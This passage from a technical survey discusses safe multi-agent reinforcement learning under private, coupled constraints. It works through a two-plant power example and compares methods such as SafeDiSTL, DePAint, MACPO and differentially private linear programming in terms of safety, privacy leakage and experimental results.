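Each robot first finds the action that does most for its own safety, judged by the obstacle that threatens it most. If its capability is still negative, it divides the deficit among its neighbours and asks each to cover a share. Each neighbour then restricts itself to actions that satisfy all the requests it has received. If no such action exists, it chooses a compromise and reports how far the compromise falls short. The robot that asked for help passes the shortfall on to neighbours that can still do more, and the process repeats until no deficit remains.

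In the two-plant example, suppose the draws are (3, 2) and A is heating up a furnace, so its draw must rise by at least 2 units per hour. The transformer allows a combined rise of only 1 unit per hour, so A has a deficit of 1 and asks B to offset it. B can do so by lowering its own draw at 1 unit per hour. If B can manage only 0.6, it reports a shortfall of 0.4. A has no other neighbour to ask, so the transformer's safety condition will fail.

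B learns from the request how much help A needs. If B knows how fast the furnace must heat up, it can subtract the deficit of 1 from the rise of 2 and conclude that the transformer's slack is 1. Since the plants are drawing 5 units in total, the limit must be 6. If B doesn't know about the furnace, one request is consistent with many limits, but a series of requests would narrow them down. If A sends no request, B learns that A can cope by itself. A also learns from B's reply that B can't lower its draw by more than 0.6 per hour.

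Besides these shared numbers, a neighbour needs the coefficient a_ij to interpret a request. This coefficient depends on the obstacle and on the requesting robot's safety condition, so the method assumes that neighbours know a good deal about each other's constraints while they operate.

Requests can also conflict. If some direction of movement improves the safety of every neighbour that has asked, a robot can always find an action that helps them all, at least when nothing limits the size of its actions. No such direction exists if one neighbour needs B to draw more and another needs it to draw less. An earlier version, Butler, Leung and Paré (2023), *Collaborative Safe Formation Control for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, steered three simulated robots through a field of obstacles but warned that the exchange might never settle if requests conflicted. The 2024 paper proves that the exchange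 settles in a number of rounds proportional to the size of the problem if the communication network is a tree and each robot faces a single obstacle. For fully connected groups with several obstacles, the evidence comes from simulations with up to eight robots. The safety guarantee applies only while the exchange leaves every robot with at least one permitted action.

### Dividing the blame during training

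*SafeDiSTL*, from October 2026, divides the penalty for breaking a joint constraint rather than giving each agent a separate permitted set. When a group of learning agents breaks the constraint, each agent's share of the penalty depends on how strongly its actions influenced the violation. The method is designed this way because equal penalties can teach agents the wrong behaviour. For example, if three robots carry a package into an obstacle, one of them may need to push sideways while the other two carry on as before. Penalising all three equally can leave them deadlocked.

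The method writes the constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, such as "the package never touches an obstacle". This reduces an episode to one number, the smallest margin by which the constraint is met at any moment. The penalty for an episode is its worst violation, so a later violation adds to the penalty only if it is worse than every earlier one. The trainer uses a model of the environment to calculate how sensitive the smallest margin is to each agent's action at each step. Whenever the worst violation grows, each agent receives a share of the increase in proportion to how sensitive the margin is to its action at that step.

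Suppose the plants run for one step at (6, 4). The transformer is 4 units over its limit and the cable is 6 over, so the cost is 6, the larger of the two. A unit drawn by B loads the cable twice as much as one drawn by A, so B's sensitivity is twice A's. Leaving aside a smoothing step in the calculation, A is assigned a cost of 4 and B a cost of 8, which average to the original 6. The trainer uses these individual costs to improve each policy. It also raises a multiplier, the penalty weight on breaking the constraint, when the average undivided cost exceeds its budget. The budget limits the average size of the worst violation, so individual episodes can still break the constraint.

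The experiments covered three tasks, each with six training runs per method. The first was the package task described earlier. In the second, four agents had to reach a goal through narrow passages without losing radio contact. In the third, six city districts controlled how much traffic they sent into a shared centre with a limit on the number of vehicles. The table compares SafeDiSTL with a version that divides the same cost equally, and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, an existing method that also penalizes violations.

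| Task and measure | SafeDiSTL | Equal shares | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package, one obstacle: reached goal safely | 35.6% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Package, two obstacles: reached goal safely | 16.2% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Package, three obstacles: reached goal safely | 3.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Navigation: reached goal safely | 43.9% | 2.6% | 32.8% |
| Traffic: trips, relative to unconstrained learning | 71.4% | 78.6% | 42.5% |

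Dividing the blame helped clearly in the package and navigation tasks. In the traffic task, equal shares allowed more trips, and both versions cut the time above the limit to 0.5% or less of its level under unconstrained learning. Telling the districts apart probably helps less here because they affect the centre in much the same way.

SafeDiSTL wasn't always the safest method if we ignore whether the agents reached the goal. With three obstacles, it avoided contact in 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 62.2% for equal shares. But the agents trained with equal shares never reached the goal.

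The sensitivity measures how much an agent influenced the violation, but not in which direction. An agent pulling the package away from an obstacle can therefore receive as much blame as one pushing it closer. The method also needs either a model that lets the trainer trace the effects of each action or many extra simulations to estimate them.

After training with SafeDiSTL, each agent acts alone on its own observations. But training requires a formula for the joint constraint, so A and B would have to give the trainer both limits before SafeDiSTL could divide the constraint between them.

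## Can agents learn to satisfy constraints they never exchange?

SafeDiSTL needs a trainer who knows every constraint. The two plants can do without one if each attaches a penalty to its own limit and tells the other only the size of the penalty. When the transformer carries too much, A raises its penalty and both plants draw less. This is primal-dual learning, a standard way to train agents under constraints.

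The method starts from the Lagrangian, which subtracts a charge for each constraint from the public goal f:

L(a, λ) = f(a) − Σ_i λ_i · g_i(a)

The multiplier λ_i, which can't be negative, weights agent i's constraint in L. The agents look for a joint action a that makes L large, while the multipliers are adjusted to make L small. If a breaks agent i's constraint, g_i(a) is positive and raising λ_i lowers L without limit, so only a safe joint action can keep L high.

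Learning alternates between two steps. The agents first move the joint action in the direction that increases L fastest, and each agent then adjusts its own multiplier:

a ← a + η · ∇_a L(a, λ)

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η · g_i(a))

Here η is the step size. For the two plants, the first step becomes

x_A ← x_A + η (2 − λ_A − λ_B)

x_B ← x_B + η (3 − λ_A − 2λ_B)

with both draws kept between 0 and 6. A can measure the load on its own transformer, so it can update λ_A without knowing anything about B's cable. All it needs from B is the charge for each unit that A draws, which is λ_B. B likewise needs only λ_A. Neither plant ever sends its limit.

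With a step size of 1 and everything starting at zero, the plants go through these rounds:

| Round | Draws (x_A, x_B) | Slack of A | Slack of B | New λ_A | New λ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 6) | −4 | −8 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both prices are still zero when the plants choose (4, 6), so nothing deters them from overloading both the transformer and the cable. The prices then jump to 4 and 8, and both plants cut their draw to zero. With no power being drawn, the prices fall back to zero, and the cycle repeats forever.

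A smaller step size η makes the overload milder but longer. With η at 0.1 and fractional draws, the cable's overload peaks at about 3.4 units instead of 8, but it lasts for twelve consecutive rounds. Some overload is unavoidable if the prices start at zero. The right prices are 1 and 1, because neither plant then gains by changing its draw. A price rises only while its constraint is broken, by η times the overload each round. To lift a price from 0 to 1, the overloads must add up to at least 1/η, which is 10 when η is 0.1. Higher starting prices don't necessarily help. If both start at 5 and the step size is 1, they drop to zero after one safe round and the same cycle begins.

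Even at the right prices, the plants have no reason to choose (4, 2) over any other joint action, because when both multipliers are 1, L equals 14 for all 49, including (6, 6). Over one cycle, however, the draws average (2, 3), which satisfies both limits and is worth 13. The cycle is therefore acceptable if the limits apply to average draws, but not if they apply to peak draws.

Guarantees for primal-dual methods often have this form. Ding and colleagues, for example, prove that the total violation during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero.

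Prices can also fail because constrained Markov potential games lack strong duality, as Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues point out. A problem has strong duality if the best prices lead to the same value as solving the constrained problem directly, and single-agent problems have this property. In a potential game, one shared function tracks what each agent gains by changing its policy, so the problem affects even agents with well-aligned interests. A single agent can mix two good policies by tossing a coin, but several agents who toss their own coins will sometimes end up following different plans. Alatur and colleagues therefore call price-based methods "inapplicable and potentially unsafe" in these games. They instead have the agents take turns, each solving its own constrained problem while the others' policies stay fixed.

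### How DePAint works

DePAint (Hassan and colleagues, 2023) is the early algorithm closest to the two plants' problem. It keeps each agent's reward and constraints private, and agents communicate only with their neighbours in a network. All agents see the full state and the joint action.

Its direct predecessor is Safe Dec-PG, an algorithm from Lu, Zhang and colleagues' *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Each agent keeps its own copy of the whole team's policy, adjusts it to suit its own reward and constraints, then averages it with its neighbours' copies, so that all the copies gradually come to agree. Gu and colleagues object that this forces neighbouring agents to share parameters, which can lead to worse solutions. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*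 (2024) similarly criticises an earlier decentralised method for assuming that the agents are all alike.

The objection seems misplaced for Safe Dec-PG as Lu and colleagues define it. Each copy contains separate parameters for every agent, so the agents can agree on the copies and still behave differently. The drawback is weaker privacy, because every agent learns every other agent's policy. If B's policy never draws more than 4, A can guess that B's private constraint sets that limit.

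DePAint uses the same kind of copies. In each round, every agent runs its copy of the joint policy several times and records its own rewards and constraint values. From these it estimates its slack and how a change in the policy would affect L. It smooths these estimates by combining them with those from earlier rounds, then exchanges them with its neighbours to track the team average. Finally, it moves its policy and multiplier in the direction of these averages, and averages both with its neighbours' values.

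Hassan and colleagues turn peak constraints into penalties. Their average constraint requires agent i's expected total utility, J_i, to be at least c_i. Whenever a step breaks the peak constraint, they subtract a large number M from that step's utility. M is larger than the agent's largest possible slack, so they argue that breaking the peak constraint always breaks the average constraint too.

This argument overlooks that J_i is an expectation. The new constraint only requires

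E[ Σ_t γ^t · I_i(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ (J_i − c_i) / M

where I_i is 1 at a step that breaks the peak constraint and 0 otherwise, and J_i is the utility before the penalty. Suppose plant A's average constraint has a slack of 1 and M is 100. A policy that trips the transformer on the first step of one run in 100 still passes. Trips later in a run count for less because of the discount factor γ, so the policy could cause more of them. Raising M makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out unless the average constraint has no slack to spare. The penalty therefore turns a limit that must hold at every step into a limit on how often the agent may break it.

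### A price for the sum

DePAint has a more serious problem with joint safety. Hassan and colleagues begin with a separate multiplier for each agent, as the theory requires. But their update rules then average the multipliers across the network, along with the slack estimates that drive them. As the agents approach agreement, they all end up with practically the same multiplier, λ, which changes according to

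λ ← max( 0, λ − η · (average slack of all agents) )

This price rises only when the average slack is negative, so one agent's spare capacity can offset another's overload. The method therefore enforces only the sum of the constraints.

For the two plants, adding the constraints gives 2x_A + 3x_B ≤ 14. The joint action (1, 4) meets this exactly, although it overloads B's cable by 1 unit, because A's transformer has 1 unit to spare. It is also worth 14, the same as the safe action (4, 2), so the method does not favor the safe one. Among whole-number draws, (1, 4) is the only unsafe joint action that satisfies the summed constraint, but many unsafe fractional draws also satisfy it, including some that overload A.

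The summed constraint also depends on the units each agent uses. If A measured its load in tenths of a unit, its slack would count ten times as much. At (0, 5), A would then report a slack of 10 and B a slack of −2. The total is positive, so this joint action, which is worth 15, would satisfy the summed constraint even though it overloads the cable by 2 units.

The remedy is to average the policies but let each agent keep its own multiplier, as in Lu and colleagues' formulation of Safe Dec-PG, where agents have to agree only on policy parameters. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also keep every constraint separate in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*. They describe this as stricter and easier to interpret than constraining the average.

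Hassan and colleagues tested DePAint in two simulated settings. In the first, three to five agents had to reach their own landmarks without colliding, keep a certain average distance from each other and stay inside a box, which was the peak constraint. The second was a chase with two, three or five predators and prey under similar constraints. DePAint earned more reward than CMIX, a centralised algorithm, in the landmark task with four or five agents. Its results hardly depended on whether the communication network was a ring, fully connected or bipartite.

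These experiments couldn't have revealed the problem with the multipliers. The published curves show the team's combined reward and utility, so one agent's slack can mask another's violation of its limit. Hassan and colleagues also don't report how often agents left the box.

Their theorem doesn't answer the question either. It guarantees that the algorithm comes close to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the Lagrangian, and that the number of trials needed grows with the cube of the desired accuracy. The proof takes this rate from earlier work on decentralised learning without constraints. Even if the rate holds with constraints, a stationary point for a shared multiplier solves the problem with the summed constraint, not the agents' original problem.

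### What the messages reveal

Hassan and colleagues call DePAint privacy-preserving because no central controller collects the agents' rewards and constraints. But each agent sends its neighbours the estimate of its slack that it uses to update its multiplier. The first message contains the unsmoothed estimate, and later ones contain smoothed versions.

Since every agent also knows the joint policy, a neighbour can match each reported slack to the behaviour that produced it. Suppose B reports a slack of 8 when the plants draw (0, 0), 7 at (1, 0) and 6 at (0, 1). If A assumes that B's constraint is linear, it can work out x_A + 2x_B ≤ 8 from these three reports. In real training the reports would be noisy estimates for random policies, so A would need more of them, but it gets a new one every round.

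B could try to hide its slack by adding it to the running average and sending only the sum. With only two plants, this wouldn't help, because A knows the messages it sent and received, so it can reproduce B's running average and subtract it.

Exchanging only prices reveals almost as much. In the worked example, λ_B jumps from 0 to 8 after the plants draw (4, 6). The step size is 1, so the cable must have been 8 units over its limit. If A knows that a unit drawn by B counts double, it can calculate a load of 16 and a limit of 8. If A knows only that the constraint is linear, it needs three price changes at joint actions that don't lie on one line, and the price must stay above zero throughout. With a step size of 0.1, the plants' path curves as soon as the cable is overloaded, so A gets these three changes within a few rounds. A would need twelve yes-or-no questions to map B's limit. Prices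 are faster because each change shows how far the plants are from the limit as well as which side they are on.

Agents that share neither slack nor prices can still reveal private information through their copies of the policy. *Private Learning on Networks* shows this with three agents minimising the sum of their private functions of a single number x. In each round, an agent averages its estimate of the best x with its neighbours' estimates, then moves it a little in the direction that lowers its own function. An observer who sees all the estimates and knows the network and the step sizes can calculate this average and subtract it from the agent's next estimate. The remainder is the step size times the slope of the agent's private function.

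In the example, agent 1 is curious and the other two agents have the private functions

f_2(x) = (x − 2)² + (x − 2)⁴

f_3(x) = (x − 3)⁴

Over 300 rounds, agent 1 collects the slopes at many values of x, fits a polynomial to them and integrates it. f_2 expands to x⁴ − 8x³ + 25x² − 36x + 20. Agent 1 recovers every term except the final 20, because adding a constant to a function doesn't change its slope. It recovers f_3 the same way, again without the constant.

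An observer who learns only the slopes of a private goal misses little, because the constant term doesn't affect which x is best. In a private constraint, however, the constant sets the limit. The slopes of x_A + 2x_B − 8 show that B's draw counts double, but not that the cable carries 8 units. In primal-dual learning, the policy updates expose the slopes and the multiplier updates expose the slack, from which an observer can calculate the constant.

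The same attack applies, at least in part, to Safe Dec-PG. Its agents share policy copies, and changes in those copies reveal a running estimate of the team's gradient, which combines each agent's reward with its weighted constraints. Isolating one agent's constraint from this combination is harder than recovering a single private function, especially in a large team. But if there are only two plants and both know the goal, A can subtract everything except B's constraint.

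*Private Learning on Networks* proposes that agents first secretly exchange random functions that cancel out in the total. Each agent then works with a disguised version of its own function, and the group still minimises the sum of the original functions. The paper proves that if the network is well enough connected, curious agents can't distinguish the other agents' true functions from any alternatives with the same sum, even when they collude.

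This defence doesn't suit the two plants, because if A learns the sum of the functions, it can subtract its own and obtain B's. Larger groups don't have this problem, but the disguise still preserves only the sum, while joint safety depends on each constraint separately. Adding random noise to the messages would also hide the functions, but some accuracy would be lost.

### Keeping every update safe

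A price reacts only after an agent has broken its constraint. Gu and colleagues' algorithm MACPO instead tries to predict whether an update would break a constraint before making it. The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each may move only a short distance from its old policy. The guarantee relies on a bound on agent i's expected cost J_i:

J_i(new) ≤ J_i(old) + L_i + ν_i · Σ_h D_h

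L_i is the predicted effect of agent i's own policy change. D_h is the distance between agent h's old and new policies in the state where they differ most. The weight ν_i grows with how much agent i's choice of action can affect its cost. Each agent picks an update that keeps this bound below its limit, after accounting for how far the agents that updated earlier have moved. If the bound is right and the first policy is safe, every later policy is safe.

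However, the bound seems to have a gap. It accounts for other agents only through the distances D_h. When an agent changes its probabilities by a small amount ε, D_h is proportional to ε², but another agent's cost can change in proportion to ε, which shrinks much more slowly.

Suppose one driver's behaviour decides whether a traffic jam forms, and a second driver, who can only drive straight on, incurs a cost of 1 if it does. If the first driver raises the probability of a jam from 10% to 11%, the second driver's expected cost rises by about 0.01. But the bound on this increase is zero, because the second driver hasn't changed its policy, which makes L_i zero, and has no choice of action, which makes ν_i zero. The promise of safety at every update therefore looks doubtful even for the idealised procedure. Gu and colleagues describe this kind of delayed harm in their example of a car that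 runs a red light.

The theorem doesn't cover the two plants, because each plant's costs depend directly on the other's actions. The procedure also needs cost estimates for every agent's constraints at each update, so whoever runs it learns about both limits.

The working version of MACPO replaces the largest distance over all states with an average, and the costs with linear approximations. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can break a constraint. If it does, and there is only one constraint, the agent takes a recovery step that lowers its cost and ignores reward. In their experiments, each agent controlled part of a simulated robot's body and had to avoid dangerous areas. Both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses Lagrange multipliers instead, started with unsafe policies and quickly reduced costs to almost zero.

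In a later comparison, the method with the stronger theory did not perform better. Patel and Truong (*Co2PO*, 2026) trained several algorithms on robots that had to move quickly without exceeding a cost budget, and measured the average cost per episode at regular checkpoints.

| Method | Highest cost during training | Final cost | Best return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraints | 855 | 525.34 | 866 |
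| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1.54 | 1,593 |
| MACPO | 79 | 6.94 | 738 |
| Co2PO | 231 | 12.30 | 1,709 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed far safer during training than MACPO and earned more than twice the return. Untrained robots barely move, which probably gives the Lagrange multiplier time to rise before speed becomes a problem. The two plants don't have that time, because their draws reach dangerous levels in two rounds. The measurements could also have missed short bursts of high cost between checkpoints. In a harder set of tasks, where agents navigated a shared space with several goals, Patel and Truong report that no method reduced its cost to the budget before training ended.

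Co2PO tries to prevent violations by having agents warn each other. Each agent learns to predict from its own observations whether it will incur a high cost in the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high, it posts a message to a shared board summarizing its position, what it intends to do and whether it will give way. The other agents take these messages into account when they act. Co2PO allows violations early in training so that agents can explore, which explains its high peak.

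Such warnings would reveal private constraints too. If B posts one whenever the plants come close to overloading its cable, A can map the boundary by noting when the warnings appear. Co2PO also has a single budget for the team's average cost, so one agent's slack can make up for another's violation, as in DePAint.

### Sharing multipliers only with neighbours

If multipliers reveal constraints, agents could at least limit who receives their multipliers. In Ying and colleagues' method, each agent sends its multiplier and its estimates of future reward and cost only to agents within a chosen number of steps in the network. A larger radius improves the updates but reveals each agent's information to more agents. The error from ignoring distant agents shrinks exponentially as the radius grows, provided that agents' influence on each other fades quickly with distance. In a test with 20 agents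 moving a ball together, a radius of one step performed about as well as a radius of three, so agents may not need to share widely.

In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further and treat multipliers as sensitive. They criticise Ying and colleagues' method for requiring every agent's multiplier, although Ying and colleagues describe sending multipliers only within the chosen radius. In Dai and colleagues' algorithm, each agent gives its true multiplier only to its immediate neighbours. The others use estimates, which agents pass along and average over a separate communication network.

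The protection doesn't last, because Dai and colleagues also prove that these estimates converge to the true values. With enough training, every agent can estimate every other agent's multiplier to any desired accuracy, even if the two have never communicated directly. The algorithm needs this convergence because the agents' updates depend on accurate multipliers.

The agents also share their constraint values at each step, and send them further than the true multipliers. In the paper's experiment, 25 agents in a five-by-five grid send data packets through 16 shared access points. Agents are neighbours if they share an access point, and each agent's constraint values reach agents up to three links away, so the nine agents not on the grid's edge receive constraint values from all 25. An agent's immediate neighbours also receive its true multiplier, and can estimate its limit by comparing changes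 in the multiplier with the constraint values.

Each agent's budget in this experiment allowed it to transmit in about 36% of time slots. All the algorithms began over budget. Over 16 training runs, Dai and colleagues' algorithm was the first to get within budget on average, and it ended furthest under budget and with the highest reward. As with DePAint, though, the published curve is an average over all agents, so it doesn't show whether each one kept to its own budget.

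The theory does not guarantee that agents will learn to satisfy the constraints. Dai and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies found during training is nearly stationary, but they state that a stationary policy may still break the constraints. In the example of the two plants, at prices of 1 and 1, neither plant can improve the Lagrangian by changing its draw, so even (6, 6) is stationary, although it overloads the transformer by 6 units and the cable by 10.

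Dai and colleagues leave a bound on constraint violations and a formal privacy guarantee to future work. For privacy, they suggest applying differential privacy to the parameters that agents send each other.

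## Can noise hide a constraint without breaking it?

Nominal leakage is a lower bound only for methods that deliver the exact best joint action. Plants that accept a slightly worse joint action can reveal less, for instance by adding random noise so that their actions could fit more than one limit. Differential privacy, which Dai and colleagues suggest for their agents' messages, measures how much such noise hides.

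Hsu, Roth and colleagues (2014), in *Privately Solving Linear Programs*, give the standard definition for databases of personal records, where two databases are neighbours if they differ in one record. For the two plants, a limit can play the role of a record. Let b be the list of limits, here (6, 8), and let b′ be a neighbouring list, in which one plant's limit differs by at most Δ. A randomised procedure M turns the limits into something that others can see. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours b and b′ and every set S of possible outputs,

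Pr[ M(b) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(b′) ∈ S ] + δ

Suppose A thinks that B's limit is equally likely to be 7 or 8, and that these two limits count as neighbours. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no output can make A more than 73% sure of either. If ε is 3, A can become 95% sure. A positive δ allows for rare outputs that reveal more. *Guaranteed Feasibility in Differentially Private Linearly Constrained Convex Optimization* (Benvenuti, Bialy and colleagues, 2024) lists typical values of 0.1 to 10 for ε and 0 to 0.05 for δ. An ε of 10 could let A become 99.995% sure, even with δ at 0.

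The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most the protected quantity can change between neighbours. If the plants publish their limits with noise, the sensitivity is Δ.

Differential privacy hides small differences better than large ones. If Δ is 1 and ε is 1, an output can be up to 2.7 times as likely under a limit of 8 as under 7, but up to 148 times as likely under 8 as under 3. The guarantee also covers only what M publishes, so if A hears B's circuit breaker trip, noise in M won't hide that. But nobody can weaken the guarantee by doing further calculations on the published output.

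### Noise on coordination signals

Han, Topcu and Pappas (2014), in *Differentially Private Distributed Constrained Optimization*, add noise to the messages that coordinate a group. In their main example, a server helps electric cars to charge without straining the grid. In each round it broadcasts a signal p, which shows how the cost to the grid changes with the total load at each time of day. Each user i then updates its charging schedule r_i:

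r_i ← Π_i( r_i − α · (p + w) )

Here α is the step size, w is the noise, and Π_i gives the closest schedule that meets user i's constraints, such as when the car is plugged in and how much energy it needs. Without noise, an adversary who colludes with all users but one could subtract their schedules from the total and recover the remaining user's schedule.

The noise can make schedules less efficient but not unsafe, because each user applies its exact constraints after receiving the noisy signal. More rounds require more noise per round, since each signal depends on all the earlier updates and one total ε is split across the rounds. The noise scale is proportional to K(K − 1), where K is the number of rounds, so going from 6 rounds to 12 makes it more than four times as large.

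Han and colleagues simulated 100,000 cars in an area with 500,000 households. The noise hid changes of up to an hour in when a car was available and up to 3 kilowatt-hours in the energy it needed. With ε at 0.1 and six rounds, the total load followed the best schedule with some extra fluctuations. Large groups help because one user barely affects the total.

There are only two plants, so neither can hide among many others as a car can. Each car's constraints also cover only its own charging, whereas A's limit covers both plants' draws and A can't correct B's. Adding noise to the prices the plants exchange in primal-dual learning could therefore cause an overload. Suppose the plants are at (4, 2) with both prices at 1, and noise makes B's price look like 0.5 to A. A will then raise its draw, although the transformer and the cable are both full. Noisy signals would be safe if the plants had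 already agreed on caps of 4 and 2, since each could then enforce its own cap.

Dvorkin, Fioretto and colleagues (2020) also object, in *Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Feasibility Guarantees*, that such methods protect the messages but not the final solution, so A would still see the effect of B's draw on its transformer.

### Why ordinary noise breaks limits

The plants could instead add noise to the limits themselves and then look for the best joint action. Everything they computed from the noisy limits would be private, including the final draws. The usual choice is Laplace noise, which has the density

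(ε / 2Δ) · e^(−ε|ν|/Δ)

at each value ν. It is symmetric around zero, so it loosens a limit half the time. If both plants add it independently, at least one limit becomes too loose in three cases out of four. The plants would then use the extra room, because the best joint action uses both limits fully. If noise raised B's limit to 8.5, for example, they would choose (3.5, 2.5), assuming fractional draws, and overload the cable by half a unit.

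Subtracting a safety margin s from each limit makes this rarer but can't rule it out, because Laplace noise has no maximum. The noise exceeds the margin with probability ½ · e^(−εs/Δ), which is 2.5% when s = 3 and ε = Δ = 1.

Hsu and colleagues show that some violations are unavoidable if neighbouring problems can differ by an arbitrary constraint. For any solution that a private method is likely to produce, a neighbouring problem can include an extra constraint that the solution badly violates. Privacy requires the method to be almost as likely to produce that solution on the neighbouring problem, so it will probably violate the extra constraint. They therefore look for solutions that approximately satisfy most constraints and may violate the rest by any amount. If a change in the data can alter the constraints only slightly, they can keep every violation small.

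Later work reduces the number of violated constraints. *Solving Linear Programs with Differential Privacy* (Ene, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of variables, divided by ε. *Solving Positive Linear Programs with Differential Privacy* (Ene, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) improves earlier bounds for problems without negative coefficients or variables, which include the two plants' problem. These results are useful when there are thousands of constraints and violating a few doesn't matter. With only two constraints, a bound of this size doesn't rule out violating both, and any violation would exceed the limit of someone's transformer.

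### Noise that can only tighten a limit

Muñoz Medina, Syed and colleagues (2020), in *Private Optimization Without Constraint Violations*, avoid violations altogether by using noise with a maximum. They consider constraints of the form Ax ≤ b, where the coefficients A are public and the limits b are private. Each limit b_i is replaced with

b̄_i = max( b_i − s + η_i, b*_i )

The noise η_i has the same shape as Laplace noise but always lies between −s and s, so b̄_i is never higher than b_i. The noise also can't push the limit below b*_i, the lowest value it could have, which is public.

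To see how large s must be, compare a limit of b with a neighbouring limit of b − Δ, ignoring the public minimum. The published value lies between b − 2s and b in one case, and between b − Δ − 2s and b − Δ in the other. Where these ranges overlap, no value is more than e^ε times as likely under one limit as under the other. But values above b − Δ can come only from the higher limit, so publishing one rules out the lower limit completely. This happens with probability

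(e^ε − 1) / ( 2(e^(εs/Δ) − 1) )

Muñoz Medina and colleagues allow for such giveaways at both ends of the range and for each of m limits. Multiplying the probability by 2m, setting the result equal to δ and solving for s gives

s = (Δ/ε) · ln( m(e^ε − 1)/δ + 1 )

The margin is proportional to Δ but grows only slowly as δ shrinks. For a single limit with ε = 1, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the margin from 3.6Δ to 5.8Δ.

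Suppose the two plants use a margin of 1 and noise between −1 and 1. Their published limits average 5 and 7, for which the best joint action is (3, 2), worth 12 instead of 14. In the worst case, the noise is −1 for both plants and the limits are 4 and 6, so the best joint action is (2, 2), worth 10. Each unit taken off either limit lowers the value by one unit, which matches the multipliers of 1 and 1. If the plants can draw only whole units, a published limit of 5.7 is no better than 5, and the average value drops to 11.

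This margin hides very little. In half of all draws B publishes a limit above 7, so A can rule out 7 as the true limit. The table shows the margin needed to hide a one-unit difference in one plant's limit, with δ at 0.05. The last column shows the largest difference that a margin of 1 can hide.

| ε | How sure A can become between two neighbouring limits | Margin needed to hide 1 unit | Difference hidden by a margin of 1 |
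|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11.3 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.3 | 0.77 |

The second column assumes that A starts out undecided and that the published value isn't one of the rare values that reveal the limit. If both plants used a margin of 3.6, their limits would average about 2.4 and 4.4. The best joint action for those limits is worth about 6.9, less than half the original 14.

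The margin is much smaller when one private input barely affects the limit. Muñoz Medina and colleagues tested their method on advertisers with budgets of about $10 million, where neighbouring budgets differed by at most $100. With ten advertisers, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the formula gives a margin of about $1,200, or 0.012% of a budget. The method lost almost no revenue and never broke a budget. Ordinary Laplace noise with the same margin broke many budgets when ε was small, but at ε = 1 it would exceed the margin only about three times in a million.

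In another test, 1,000 investors pooled their money to buy shares, and the size of the pool was private. With ε at 0.5 and δ at 0.00025, privacy raised the variance of the portfolio's return by about 1%.

Muñoz Medina and colleagues also prove that, in general, the possible loss of their method is within a factor of about ln m of the lowest achievable by any private method that always satisfies the constraints.

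Such a method also can't do anything useful when δ is 0. Any joint action it might choose under one set of limits would have to be one it might choose under every neighbouring set, and so on through all possible sets. The action would therefore have to be safe under all of them. The best the plants could do would be to ignore their actual limits and plan for the lowest possible ones. If everybody knew that A's limit was at least 4 and B's at least 6, they would always choose (2, 2). Guaranteeing safety therefore requires either planning for the lowest possible limits or accepting a small chance of revealing a limit.

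### Hiding the coefficients

Besides the limits, B may want to hide that a unit it draws loads the cable twice as much as a unit drawn by A. To hide this, Benvenuti and colleagues' 2024 method adds a margin and bounded noise to the constraint's coefficients, so that they can only increase. If no draw is negative, higher coefficients always tighten the constraint.

Without that condition, the cable could be overloaded. Suppose A feeds 2 units back into the grid, so that x_A = −2, and noise raises A's coefficient in B's constraint from 1 to 1.5 while leaving B's at 2. Under the published constraint, A would offset 3 units of load instead of 2, so B could draw 5.5. The true load on the cable would then be 9, one unit over the limit.

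Noise in a coefficient also uses up capacity, and the loss grows with the draw. At (4, 2), raising both of the cable's coefficients by 0.5 uses up 3 units. The method doesn't hide which coefficients are zero, so A could still learn whether its draw affects B's cable.

Benvenuti, Bialy and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Linear Programming*, protect the coefficients, the limits and the objective together, dividing ε and δ among them. The objective gets ordinary Laplace noise, because distorting it can make the choice worse but not unsafe.

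They tested this on an advertising problem like the earlier one, but with advertisers' prices private as well as their budgets. At an ε of 2, the method lost roughly 20% of revenue, compared with 0.5% for Muñoz Medina and colleagues' method, which hides only the budgets. Benvenuti and colleagues attribute the difference to hiding the coefficients. But the prices also appear in the objective, and another of their tests suggests that noise there caused much of the loss. At an ε of 1, giving the objective 99% of the privacy budget instead of a third cut the loss from 28.25% to 16.88%. The two plants' objective is public, so they would avoid this part of the loss. When only the prices were private, an approach based on Hsu and colleagues' work violated up to 51% of the constraints.

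### Private constraints in Markov decision processes

These methods also apply to agents that act over many steps. In a constrained Markov decision process, the single-agent version of the constrained Markov game, an agent can find its best policy by solving a linear program. The program's nonnegative variables are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The costs of the states are the coefficients of a constraint, and the cap on expected cost is its limit.

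Benvenuti and colleagues test this in both of their papers on an agent crossing a grid with hazardous squares. In the 2024 test, the private information was how hazardous each of these squares was. Privacy reduced the value of the policy by 18.35% at an ε of 2 and 9.45% at an ε of 3, averaged over 100 runs. They call an ε of 2 strong privacy, although it lets an undecided observer become 88% sure which of two neighbouring inputs is the true one.

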